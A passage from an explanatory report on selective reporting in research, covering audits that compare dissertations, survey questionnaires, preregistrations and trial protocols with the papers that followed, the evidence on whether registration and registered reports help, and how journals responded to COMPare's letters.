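Dropping unsupported hypotheses seems to be more common across fields than adding new ones. Cairo, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Gray (Literature) Matters*, compared dissertations in social psychology with the publications that came from them and found selective reporting in nearly half of the studies. Fully supported hypotheses were three times as likely to be published as unsupported ones, much as in management. But authors had added or altered few hypotheses. Kepes and colleagues note that management journals favor significant results that come with new theory,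 which may be why management researchers add so many hypotheses.

### Questionnaires from a survey programme

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers free of charge, on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, and TESS limits the number of questions they can ask, so they have good reason to include only those they intend to use. TESS makes the questionnaires and data public, so an auditor can compare a questionnaire with the published paper and see what was left unreported.

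In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015) found that 30% of the political science papers they examined left out at least one experimental condition, meaning a version of the experiment that researchers had assigned people to. About 60% left out at least one outcome, and only about a fifth reported every condition and outcome.

The appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* illustrates the method with a paper that Malhotra himself had co-written on how the threat of terrorism affects political opinions. The questionnaire had four conditions. One group got no information about the threat, one read an estimate of the chance of an attack, and two saw the government's colour-coded alert at different levels. The article mentioned only the first two groups. It also mentioned only four of the 11 questions that followed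 the treatment, on wiretaps, library records, liquids on planes and an attack on Iran. The seven it left out included questions about a proposed fence on the Mexican border and how worried people were about an attack.

The example also shows that the count is somewhat harsh. One of the seven missing questions was answered only by the control group, so it couldn't have measured a treatment effect. Others, about how likely people thought an attack was, may have been meant only to check that people had taken in the information. On the other hand, the team counted an outcome as reported even if the article only mentioned it.

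In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits applied the same method to 32 published psychology studies. Thirteen (41%) left out at least one condition and 23 (72%) left out at least one outcome. Only eight reported all their conditions and outcomes. The average questionnaire had 15.4 outcomes and the average article reported 10.4.

Because the data were public, Franco and colleagues could also calculate the results that the articles had omitted, which auditors of clinical trials usually can't do. The team reanalysed 17 of the studies that had left out outcomes:

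| | Reported tests | Unreported tests |
|---|---|---|
| Median P value | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Significant at 0.05 | About two thirds | About a quarter |

The reported effects were also about twice as large as the unreported ones, and the differences remained when the team compared only tests within the same study. This is some of the clearest evidence from any field that researchers choose which outcomes to report based on the results. Its main weaknesses are the small sample and the assumption that the researchers meant to run the missing tests. Franco and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad elsewhere, because TESS researchers know that outsiders will see their questionnaires, and psychologists who recruit students or online workers cheaply can add as many measures as they like.

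### Preregistrations

Psychologists have preregistered enough studies in the past decade for auditors to compare plans with papers. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. The researchers had to set aside 11 of these, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis.

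They compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points, including the hypothesis, the variables, the sample size and the analysis. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one change that the authors did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

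The 89% covers changes of very different importance. One team planned to test 80 children, accidentally tested 81 and said so. If it hadn't mentioned the extra child, that would have counted as an undisclosed deviation. Claesen and colleagues did not judge whether the changes affected the results. They sent their assessments to the articles' authors, most of whom replied, and changed 14 of the 162 assessments in response. Some authors explained that reviewers had suggested the change. Others had made a typing error in the plan or had thought a detail, such as removing duplicate entries from the same IP address, too routine to mention.

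Olmo van den Akker and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2023. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* covers 459 preregistered studies, of which 52% omitted at least one planned hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed the direction of one. Only two studies demoted a hypothesis from primary to secondary and none promoted one, although both changes are common in clinical trials.

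Only 60% of the studies had any of these changes, so most of those that omitted a hypothesis must also have added one. Some authors presumably replaced one hypothesis with another, and others may have reworded one so heavily that the auditors couldn't match it to the plan. The auditors also looked for informal predictions in the running text, where omissions are easier to find than in a list of numbered hypotheses.

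Van den Akker and colleagues expected added and changed hypotheses to be significant more often than the rest, but did not find sufficient evidence that they were. Dissertations and TESS studies show a different pattern. The study tells us less about omitted hypotheses, because it probably had too little data to test whether omission was linked to significance. Researchers who preregister may be more careful than others, or the plan may restrain them, and comparing plans with papers can't separate these explanations.

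Other audits also show that undisclosed changes are common. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* found frequent undisclosed deviations in 300 studies, and many plans that were too vague to restrict researchers much. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies, 65% of which had undisclosed deviations, though later studies followed their plans more closely than earlier ones.

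Claesen and colleagues cite George Ofosu and Daniel Posner's review of 93 plans registered in economics and political science between 2011 and 2016. More than a third of the resulting papers did not follow the planned hypotheses. In 18% of the papers, researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and 82% of the time they did not disclose this.

A newer project should show how many registered hypotheses in economics never have a result made public. Hoces de la Guardia (2024) describes a team that has gone through 230 studies from the American Economic Association's trial registry, looking for a numerical result for every hypothesis anywhere in the public record. Checking each study takes about 11 hours, compared with one to seven for a trial in COMPare. According to *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026), the share of original questions that researchers never report on is still unknown.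 The team is also running an experiment on the studies' authors to learn what keeps them from reporting the missing results.

### What researchers admit

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey in which about 2,000 American psychologists reported on their own research practices. In one group, around 63% admitted that they had at some point failed to report some of a study's outcome measures, 28% that they had failed to report conditions, and 27% that they had presented an unexpected finding as predicted. In a second group, which was told that honest answers would earn more money for a charity of their choice, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. This suggests that people hide some of these practices when they are simply asked.

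Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that these figures meant far less than readers thought. John and colleagues had asked psychologists whether they had ever used each practice, so a professor who left out one measure thirty years ago counted the same as one who does it in every paper. Some of the questions cover harmless conduct, because there can be good reasons to leave out a measure. Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists whether they had used each practice and how often. When they multiplied the two answers, the estimated rates were far lower.

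They are right that a practice admitted by 63% of researchers need not appear in 63% of papers. But the TESS audits measured papers, and their rates are no lower. In psychology, 72% of the articles left out an outcome and 41% left out a condition, although only 28% of psychologists in the 2012 survey admitted ever leaving out a condition. The samples differ, and the auditors probably defined an omission more broadly than researchers do. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that the survey greatly exaggerated how often psychologists leave out outcomes or conditions.

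In a 2020 Dutch survey, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues avoided the problem with "ever" by asking 6,813 academics from all fields how often they had engaged in 11 questionable practices over the previous three years. About half reported engaging in at least one of them frequently. But the list included failings that have little to do with selective reporting, such as poor supervision of junior colleagues.

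Asking researchers about their colleagues gets around their reluctance to admit their own misconduct, but it can make misconduct look more common than it is. *I-O Psychology’s Lack of Research Integrity*, from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, cites a survey in which about half of faculty members knew someone who had withheld data that contradicted an earlier finding. Many of them could have been thinking of the same person.

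### Innocent explanations

An article can differ from its plan without anyone being dishonest. A commenter on Retraction Watch's post pointed out that a journal article rarely has room for a whole dissertation. The author has to choose which results to include, and a null result is often the least informative, since it may only mean that the sample was too small.

Lack of space explains why authors drop so much, including most of their supported hypotheses, but not why they add 619 new ones. Kepes and colleagues also reply that a shortage of space alone would not make authors drop unsupported hypotheses more often than supported ones. Their data allow a rough test, because some authors got more than one article out of a dissertation and so had more room. Those authors published 40.9% of their supported hypotheses and 18.7% of their unsupported ones, compared with 22.7% and 8.6% for authors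 with a single article. Both rates were roughly twice as high for authors with more room, but they still published supported hypotheses more often than unsupported ones.

The commenter's argument that null results are uninformative could explain that advantage without any intent to mislead. But readers would still see a 59.5% success rate for work whose rate in the dissertations was 36.7%.

Reviewers and editors are responsible for some of the changes. They sometimes ask authors to drop an unsupported hypothesis, add an analysis or shorten a paper, and several authors told Claesen and colleagues that this had happened to them. Such requests could explain almost any of the patterns, including the higher share of new hypotheses in prestigious journals, where reviewers may demand more. Kepes and colleagues could not tell from their documents who had requested which changes. But the published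 record is equally misleading whether the author or a reviewer chose the results, and an author who changes a hypothesis at a reviewer's request can still tell readers.

The possibility that students learn is harder to rule out. A student may read more, find a better theory and correct mistakes in the thesis, and better hypotheses ought to be supported more often. By then, though, the student also knows how the data came out, and can't easily keep that knowledge separate from everything else they have learned. Some evidence also counts against this explanation. If learning drove the changes, authors who waited longer before publishing should have made more of them. But four of the seven practices that Kepes and colleagues compared, such as dropping data or changing a psychological scale, were more common in articles published within five years of the dissertation, when most authors would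 not yet have had tenure.

Learning is a weaker explanation for the unreported outcomes in the TESS studies. Those researchers had planned their questions well enough to win a competitive place and had little room for unnecessary ones, yet the outcomes they left out had much weaker results than the ones they reported. The innocent explanations fit the preregistration audits better. Many of the deviations were small, researchers could often give an ordinary reason for them, and the added or changed hypotheses showed no clear tendency to be significant.

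## Do registration and registered reports reduce the problem?

Registering a study seems to reduce selective reporting only if the plan is detailed and someone checks it. Registered reports have far fewer positive results than ordinary articles, probably because their authors have less to gain from a positive result and less freedom to produce one. But nearly all of this evidence compares studies whose authors chose whether to register, and those who registered may differ from the rest in other ways.

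### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 published trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded since 1970. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease in adults and cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so missing null results are unlikely to distort the comparison much.

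| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Article named a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Treatment compared with placebo | 18 | 16 |

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration was partly responsible for the fall in the share of successful trials from 57% to 8%. Before 2000, investigators could measure many outcomes and put forward the one that came out best, and in seven of the 30 articles they didn't name a primary outcome. Later investigators had to enter their primary outcome in a public register. In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to lead with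 that measure, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebo barely changed, so later investigators had probably not switched to comparing treatments with effective drugs. Drug companies, which might be expected to favour positive results, still contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, but regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials, so investigators were probably not testing weaker ones.

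Better routine care is harder to rule out. If patients in both groups already take effective medicines, another treatment has less left to improve. The institute also became more involved, with a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials also used outcomes that are harder to improve, but this explains little of the fall in the share of trials that found a benefit. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, success meant improving a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery in 16 of the 30 trials from before 2000, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing any deaths. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards.

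A bigger weakness is the timing of registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its investigators had registered it before publication, even if the trial had already started. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many investigators probably registered partway through. Registering then could still have stopped them from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but it can't have affected the trials' design. Since investigators registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

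Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite one comparison that found no difference between the results of registered and unregistered trials. They also cite two that found larger effects in unregistered trials, one using trials from Cochrane reviews and the other using orthodontic trials.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Economists can register a trial by filling in a short form that lists the primary outcomes and how they will assign people to groups. Some also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses, the exact definition of each outcome, the statistical models and the rules for cleaning the data. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals to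 check whether the form alone reduces p-hacking and publication bias.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. If many researchers do this, their results will cluster just past the significance threshold. To check, they converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the size of an effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a P value of 0.05, so they compared the number of results between 1.46 and 1.96 with the number between 1.96 and 2.46. They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a null one. The table gives the figures from their 2022 working paper.

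| | Registered compared with unregistered trials | Registered trials with a plan compared with those without |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the chance that a result near the threshold is significant | 2 percentage points lower, possibly by chance | About 10 percentage points lower |
| How many times as likely a significant result is to be published as a null one | 1.65 compared with 1.67 | 1.38 compared with 2.09 |

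Registration alone made almost no difference, but trials with a detailed plan showed fewer signs of both problems. The plan may not explain the whole difference, because economists who write one may also be more careful in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and some author characteristics, such as where they trained, but couldn't measure carefulness.

Registration might have appeared useless for two other reasons. Randomised trials in economics show less p-hacking than other economic research, which leaves less for registration to prevent. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as registered if its researchers registered it at any time before it ended. Only 29 of the 314 articles came from trials registered before they started, and even in those articles the results bunched near the significance threshold.

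Registration may still have made researchers report more of what they tested. Articles on registered trials reported an average of 59 test results, compared with 48 for unregistered ones. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys, who compared P values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration. Fang and Humphreys found no evidence of a change near the significance threshold.

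Results in psychology are similar. The psychologists who audited the hypotheses of 459 preregistered studies later matched 193 of those studies with unregistered ones from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They left out registered reports. About 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could have been due to chance. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants compared with 116) and were more than twice as likely to include an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

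Preregistration may have had an effect even though preregistered and unregistered studies had equal shares of positive results. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have offset a fall in false positives, although the rates were still equal after the psychologists adjusted for sample size. They also counted only planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies but nearly every result in the others. Minor results are probably positive less often than the hypotheses that authors emphasise, so this difference in counting may have lowered the unregistered studies' share of positive results.

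Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found a modest difference between preregistered and other articles in sports science. They examined 2,006 articles from 2024, of which 10% were preregistered. Among articles that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the 134 preregistered articles and 57% of the 1,072 others. The results did not support it at all in 28% of the preregistered articles and 15% of the others. But in 93 of the 134 preregistered articles (69%), the registration contained no hypothesis or a different one, so it can't have held the authors to the hypothesis they published.

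### Plans that nobody checks

A plan can restrain researchers only if someone can tell what they promised and checks whether they did it. Many plans are too unclear to check. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) cites a study in which two people counted the hypotheses in the same preregistrations and agreed as little as 14% of the time. Without a clear count of the planned hypotheses, readers can't tell whether the researchers dropped one.

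Journals don't always enforce their own rules either. From January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals required authors to register any field experiment they submitted. But Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test results those journals published between 2018 and 2021 came from trials registered before they ended. Some of the articles must have been submitted before the rule took effect, and others probably complied by registering late.

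Researchers may also depart from a plan because they are short of time. Psychologist Peter Clayson compared papers on the brain's electrical responses with their registrations and found that, on average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. He told The Transmitter (*null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports*) that busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes they think won't affect the results.

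Wiseman and Watt studied a register that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at Edinburgh University set up in 2012 for experiments on supposed psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan that sets out to test a hypothesis, and they have asked for changes to almost all of them. Researchers can't alter or withdraw an accepted plan once testing has begun. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered experiments and 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered experiments from the same nine journals.

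Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists believe there is no effect to find. If they are right, chance alone should make about 5% of the hypotheses appear to be supported, and anything above that comes from selective reporting, flawed experiments or fraud. On that assumption, the excess was 42 percentage points without registration and 11 with it. Some of those 11 points may come from experiments in which participants could pick up the answers by ordinary means. Missing results may also have contributed, because researchers had not reported back on eight of the 53 registered studies and had abandoned another five.

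The checking may explain only part of the gap, because researchers who agree to it may also run better-controlled experiments. Caroline Watt helped to found the register, and she and Richard Wiseman knew which studies were registered when they coded them. Even so, the gap is much larger than in the psychology and sports science comparisons, where researchers mostly registered plans without review. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registers reduce selective reporting only when they involve serious scrutiny.

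Peer reviewers can overlook that a study had no plan, even when the article's main claim depends on having one. In *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), four laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods to make 16 new findings and then try to replicate them. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the article reported 86% replicability, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a widely used register, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

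The researchers stated that they had preregistered their analyses. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, replied that the analyses of replicability had not been preregistered. It also argued that the project had not set out to study replicability. The project's original purpose was to test whether merely investigating an effect scientifically could make it weaken in later studies. If the critique is right, the researchers switched their main outcome.

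A week after the critics wrote to them, the authors still couldn't say whether the analyses matched any preregistration, according to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023). The post suggests that the authors' reputation may have made reviewers less inclined to look for the plan. In March 2024 Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, searched the project's public files and found a plan for analysing the replications but none for testing the claim that rigorous methods had made the findings more replicable.

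*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. The investigation had taken more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the journal's reasons, which included misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (quoted in Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*).

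The retraction means that readers should have less confidence in the 86%, because the authors had seen data before they settled on how to measure replicability. It doesn't mean that the 16 findings are false or that the laboratories failed to replicate them. The project's public files let critics compare what the authors had planned with what they published, and the journal's reviewers could have done the same before publication.

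### How a registered report works

In a registered report, the journal checks the plan before the study starts and checks the article against that plan afterwards. *Cortex*, a journal of neuroscience and psychology, introduced the format in 2013. More than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

At stage 1 of a registered report, before collecting any data, the authors submit an introduction, their hypotheses, their methods and their planned analyses. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a clearer outcome while there is still time to change the study. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which is a promise to publish the finished article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. This removes the authors' main reason for wanting a significant result, because they no longer need one to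 get published. It also prevents editors and reviewers from rejecting the study because its results are null.

At stage 2, the authors submit the full article. Reviewers check that they kept to the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The authors can make only minor changes to the agreed methods, with the editor's approval. They can add exploratory analyses if they label them as such. If they secretly switch outcomes at this point, they risk losing a guaranteed publication, so they now have an incentive to report the outcomes they planned.

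If Study 329 had been a registered report, the journal would have accepted it based on a plan with two primary outcomes. Reviewers would then have compared the finished article, with its four new outcomes, with the plan they had approved. The company might still have wanted positive results for its sales force, but the investigators would not have needed them to get into the journal.

Ordinary preregistration doesn't guarantee publication, so researchers who get a null result still have to find a journal that will publish it. *Registered Reports*, an early case for the format, points out that editors and reviewers often recommend against publishing replications, and that researchers have few incentives to report negative results. Registered reports don't remove every incentive to favor positive findings. O'Mahony found that articles with more positive findings attracted more citations, among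 both registered reports and ordinary articles.

### How many results are positive

The best-known comparison is by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*. They took all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology up to November 2018. For comparison, they searched 633 journals for phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and randomly selected 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

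Many early registered reports were replications, and researchers often choose to replicate a finding because they doubt it. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications in a preprint of the same study, the rate for registered reports rose to 50%. Replications therefore explain only about six points of the 52-point gap.

Good hypotheses alone could hardly give ordinary articles a 96% rate of positive results. With a power of 0.8, researchers whose hypotheses were always true would get a significant result in only 80% of their studies. To reach 96% honestly, they would need nearly perfect power as well as hypotheses that were nearly always true. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which makes a high rate somewhat easier to reach, but they did so for both kinds of article. The rate for registered reports is much more plausible. If 52% of the hypotheses were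 true, with a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, then 44% of the results would be positive (0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.05).

The comparison can't separate outcome switching from non-publication, because registered reports discourage both. Suppose that researchers run 100 ordinary studies and that 44 would give a positive result if they followed a fixed plan. The published rate could reach 96% in either of two ways:

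- Researchers report every result accurately, and journals publish all 44 positive studies but only two of the 56 null ones.
- Journals publish all 100 studies, and researchers make 52 of the 56 null results look positive by switching outcomes, changing the analysis or using spin.

Both are extreme, and the truth is probably a mixture. In the antidepressant trials, more failures went unpublished than were disguised by outcome switching and spin combined. The balance could be quite different in psychology, because experiments there are much cheaper to run and to abandon than drug trials.

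### Is the format the cause?

Part of the gap in positive results could arise because authors choose whether to write a registered report. Researchers who doubt their hypothesis have the most to gain from a journal's promise to publish whatever they find. Those confident of success may prefer an ordinary article, which they can finish without waiting for reviewers to approve the plan. Registered reports would then have fewer positive results even if nobody switched outcomes. The format may also attract more careful researchers, who would have reported null results anyway.

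Differences between journals could matter too. O'Mahony notes that only three of the journals in Scheel and colleagues' sample published both kinds of article. Journals that offer registered reports may also require authors to share data or follow other strict rules.

O'Mahony removed this last problem by matching each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. She chose the closest matches on topic, design and type of participant. She also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first, in case ordinary articles tended to present successful hypotheses first. After she excluded articles without a recognisable hypothesis, 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary articles remained.

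*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science, matching articles by journal and year, and was itself a registered report. Wiseman and Watt cite an older example from the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which ran an early version of the format from 1976 to 1992.

| Comparison | What was counted | Positive in registered reports | Positive in ordinary articles |
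|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Scheel and colleagues, without direct replications | First hypothesis | 50% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Average share of each article's hypotheses with full or partial support | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% |
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | All hypotheses | 8% | 28% |

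O'Mahony's closer matching and fuller count shrink the gap from 52 points to 32, but it is still large and hard to explain just by registered reports testing riskier hypotheses. If power was 0.8 and nobody reported selectively, about 97% of the hypotheses in ordinary articles would have to be true for 78% of results to be positive. In registered reports, about 55% would have to be true for 46% to be positive. Few fields have theories good enough to be right 97% of the time.

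That argument is weaker if only full support counts as positive. O'Mahony's averages were then 35% for registered reports and 62% for ordinary articles. By the same calculation, hypotheses would have to be true 40% of the time in registered reports and 76% in ordinary articles, a large but possible difference. Riskier hypotheses in registered reports could therefore explain much of the gap.

O'Mahony knew which articles were registered reports when she coded them, and she had to judge whether vague hypotheses were supported. She didn't preregister the comparison because she was still developing her coding rules. She had expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in registered reports, since reviewers had examined them in advance, but she found no difference, possibly because researchers can write a clear hypothesis into an ordinary article after they know the result. In a separate check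 of 12 articles of each kind, she found some evidence of HARKing in the ordinary articles and none in the registered reports, but the sample is too small to show how much the format helps.

Tsai and colleagues found only ten registered reports to compare, so a few unusual articles could account for much of the difference. Their result for first hypotheses had a P value of 0.095, which they called "marginally significant", the kind of wording that auditors of clinical trials look for when they search for spin. Their result for all hypotheses was clearly significant, but the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports came from the same ten articles.

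Another way to deal with differences between authors is to compare articles by the same researchers. *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a study of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles, about half of them by the same lead authors. Other researchers tended to rate the registered reports higher for quality. The overlap in authors makes it less likely that registered reports scored higher only because the format attracts better researchers. But the same researcher may save risky ideas for registered reports, and a quality rating doesn't show how often authors switched outcomes. The center also promotes the format, so it has an interest in the result.

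Random assignment would remove authors' choice over whether to use an open-science practice, but researchers have rarely used it to study these practices. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* covers 105 studies, only five of them randomised experiments. In June 2026, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* described the evidence on registered reports in psychology as limited.

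Nosek and colleagues proposed a randomised trial of registered reports to the US National Science Foundation in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022). Journals in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* are running randomised trials of a related policy. Under this policy, when reviewers ask for more data or analyses, authors first submit a plan for that work, and the editor decides on the article before seeing the new results. These trials can show whether an early decision changes what authors report from the additional work, but authors have already chosen their question and seen their first results when they submit the plan.

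## Why do researchers switch outcomes, and what happens when they are told?

Researchers who leave out a planned outcome mostly say the result was uninteresting, and few seem to have meant to mislead anyone. When auditors wrote to five leading journals about discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes, the journals published fewer than half the letters, and most authors who replied defended their papers. Checking papers before publication could work better, but giving peer reviewers the registered outcomes made no clear difference in a trial at 13 journals.

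### What investigators say

In *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) compared the protocols of 59 trials with the published articles, then interviewed an investigator from each trial by telephone, for 56 minutes on average. The interviewer and the investigator both had the protocol and the article in front of them, so the investigator couldn't easily deny that an outcome was missing. Some trials appear in more than one row of the table.

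| What happened to the outcome | Trials | Outcomes | Trials where the results influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, measured and analysed, but not reported | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| Planned and measured, but not analysed | 17 | 26 | 4 |
| Planned but never measured | 5 | 13 | None reported |
| Reported but not planned | 5 | 11 | None reported |

One investigator called a cost analysis "as dull as ditchwater" because the two treatments had not differed. Another picked data according to "what best advances the story". A third blamed the journal's word limit, but said the team would have found room for a significant difference. One team left its blood samples in a freezer because the main result was null and they expected the blood tests to be null too.

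Smyth and colleagues concluded that investigators "seemed generally unaware" of how such omissions affect the medical literature, but did not count how many understood the effect. They described the omission as unintentional in all but one of the 16 trials in the first row. "Unintentional" can only mean that the investigators didn't intend to mislead, because many of them described deciding to leave the outcome out. Some knew at least part of the problem. One said they would normally publish negative results, but had left these out because they didn't help explain why the treatment should work.

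In the exceptional trial, the treatment group suffered significantly more harm. The investigator presented this finding at two scientific meetings, where colleagues thought it was probably chance because they knew of no mechanism to explain it. The team worried about how health services would react and left the finding out. "So we buried it," the investigator said, adding that a member of the public would want to know why. Even this team seems to have believed that the treatment helped people and that the harm might not be real.

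These accounts come from only 59 of the 268 trials that Smyth and colleagues approached. Investigators with industry funding were less likely to take part than those with non-commercial funding (18% compared with 31%), and some who took part may have made their reasons sound more innocent than they were. The most representative figures come from 21 trials the team drew at random from a medical database. Investigators left out at least one planned outcome in 14 of these trials, but did so because of the results in only six (29% of the 21). In two of the 21, they replaced a primary outcome with a significant one, and neither of those trials had commercial funding.

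The plan may not show what investigators cared about. Smyth, Jacoby and colleagues (2015), in *The natural history of conducting and reporting clinical trials*, used the same interviews to study how investigators design and run trials. One team had planned to measure an outcome it considered irrelevant because grant reviewers might have objected if it was missing. The investigator called this "a practical decision to make sure we got money". The outcome barely differed between the groups, and the team left it out of the article. Another investigator said that "as the trial progresses the protocol fades". Dropping an outcome may seem harmless to a team that never thought it relevant, but it still hides a null result from readers.

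### COMPare's letters

Goldacre and colleagues challenged investigators and editors in public. They wrote to the journals about all 58 trials in COMPare that had broken the CONSORT rules. Each letter reported the discrepancies without speculating about the motives for them or their effect on the trial's conclusions. The team kept to each journal's deadline and word limit so that editors couldn't reject a letter on procedural grounds.

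| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | Online at once, two of them later in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Online at once |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | In print, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | |
| All | 58 | 23 (40%) | Median delay of 99 days |

The median delay of 99 days includes the seven letters that appeared online immediately. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to respond to an article, but took as long as 257 days to print a response. During that delay, when most people may read a trial, the journal gave readers no warning that outcomes were missing or had been added.

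### The editors' objections

In emails that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues put online, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that the journal did not have room for every secondary outcome. The team replied that authors often found room for unplanned outcomes, and later pointed out that online appendices have no such limit. The editor also argued that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. They can, but the comparison can take hours, and most readers assume that the journal has already done it.

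The journal's editors later sent four identical replies saying they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that needed correcting. They may be right about most of the discrepancies, since nearly all involved secondary outcomes. But Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response* describes a kidney cancer trial in the same journal whose authors reported only four of ten planned outcomes. One missing outcome covered quality of life, anxiety and depression at six months, which could matter to a patient choosing between two cancer drugs.

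The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because investigators sometimes find that a planned outcome was a poor choice. Goldacre's COMPare team agreed that outcomes can change and asked only that authors report the change. The editors also objected that registry entries are often vague or outdated, and that protocols are a better record. The team preferred protocols too, but none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One of the five articles stated that its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. The journal then corrected the statement.

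In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication alongside their results. Lewis, in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, reported that the change followed COMPare's findings, but *Annals* told reporters it had planned the change earlier.

*JAMA* complained, with some justification, that the letters were repetitive and too vague. Some of them gave the number of missing outcomes without naming them, and left the details to COMPare's website. The team then named every misreported outcome in its later letters, but *JAMA* didn't publish those either. *JAMA* also argued that errors in a registry are mainly the responsibility of the people who run it.

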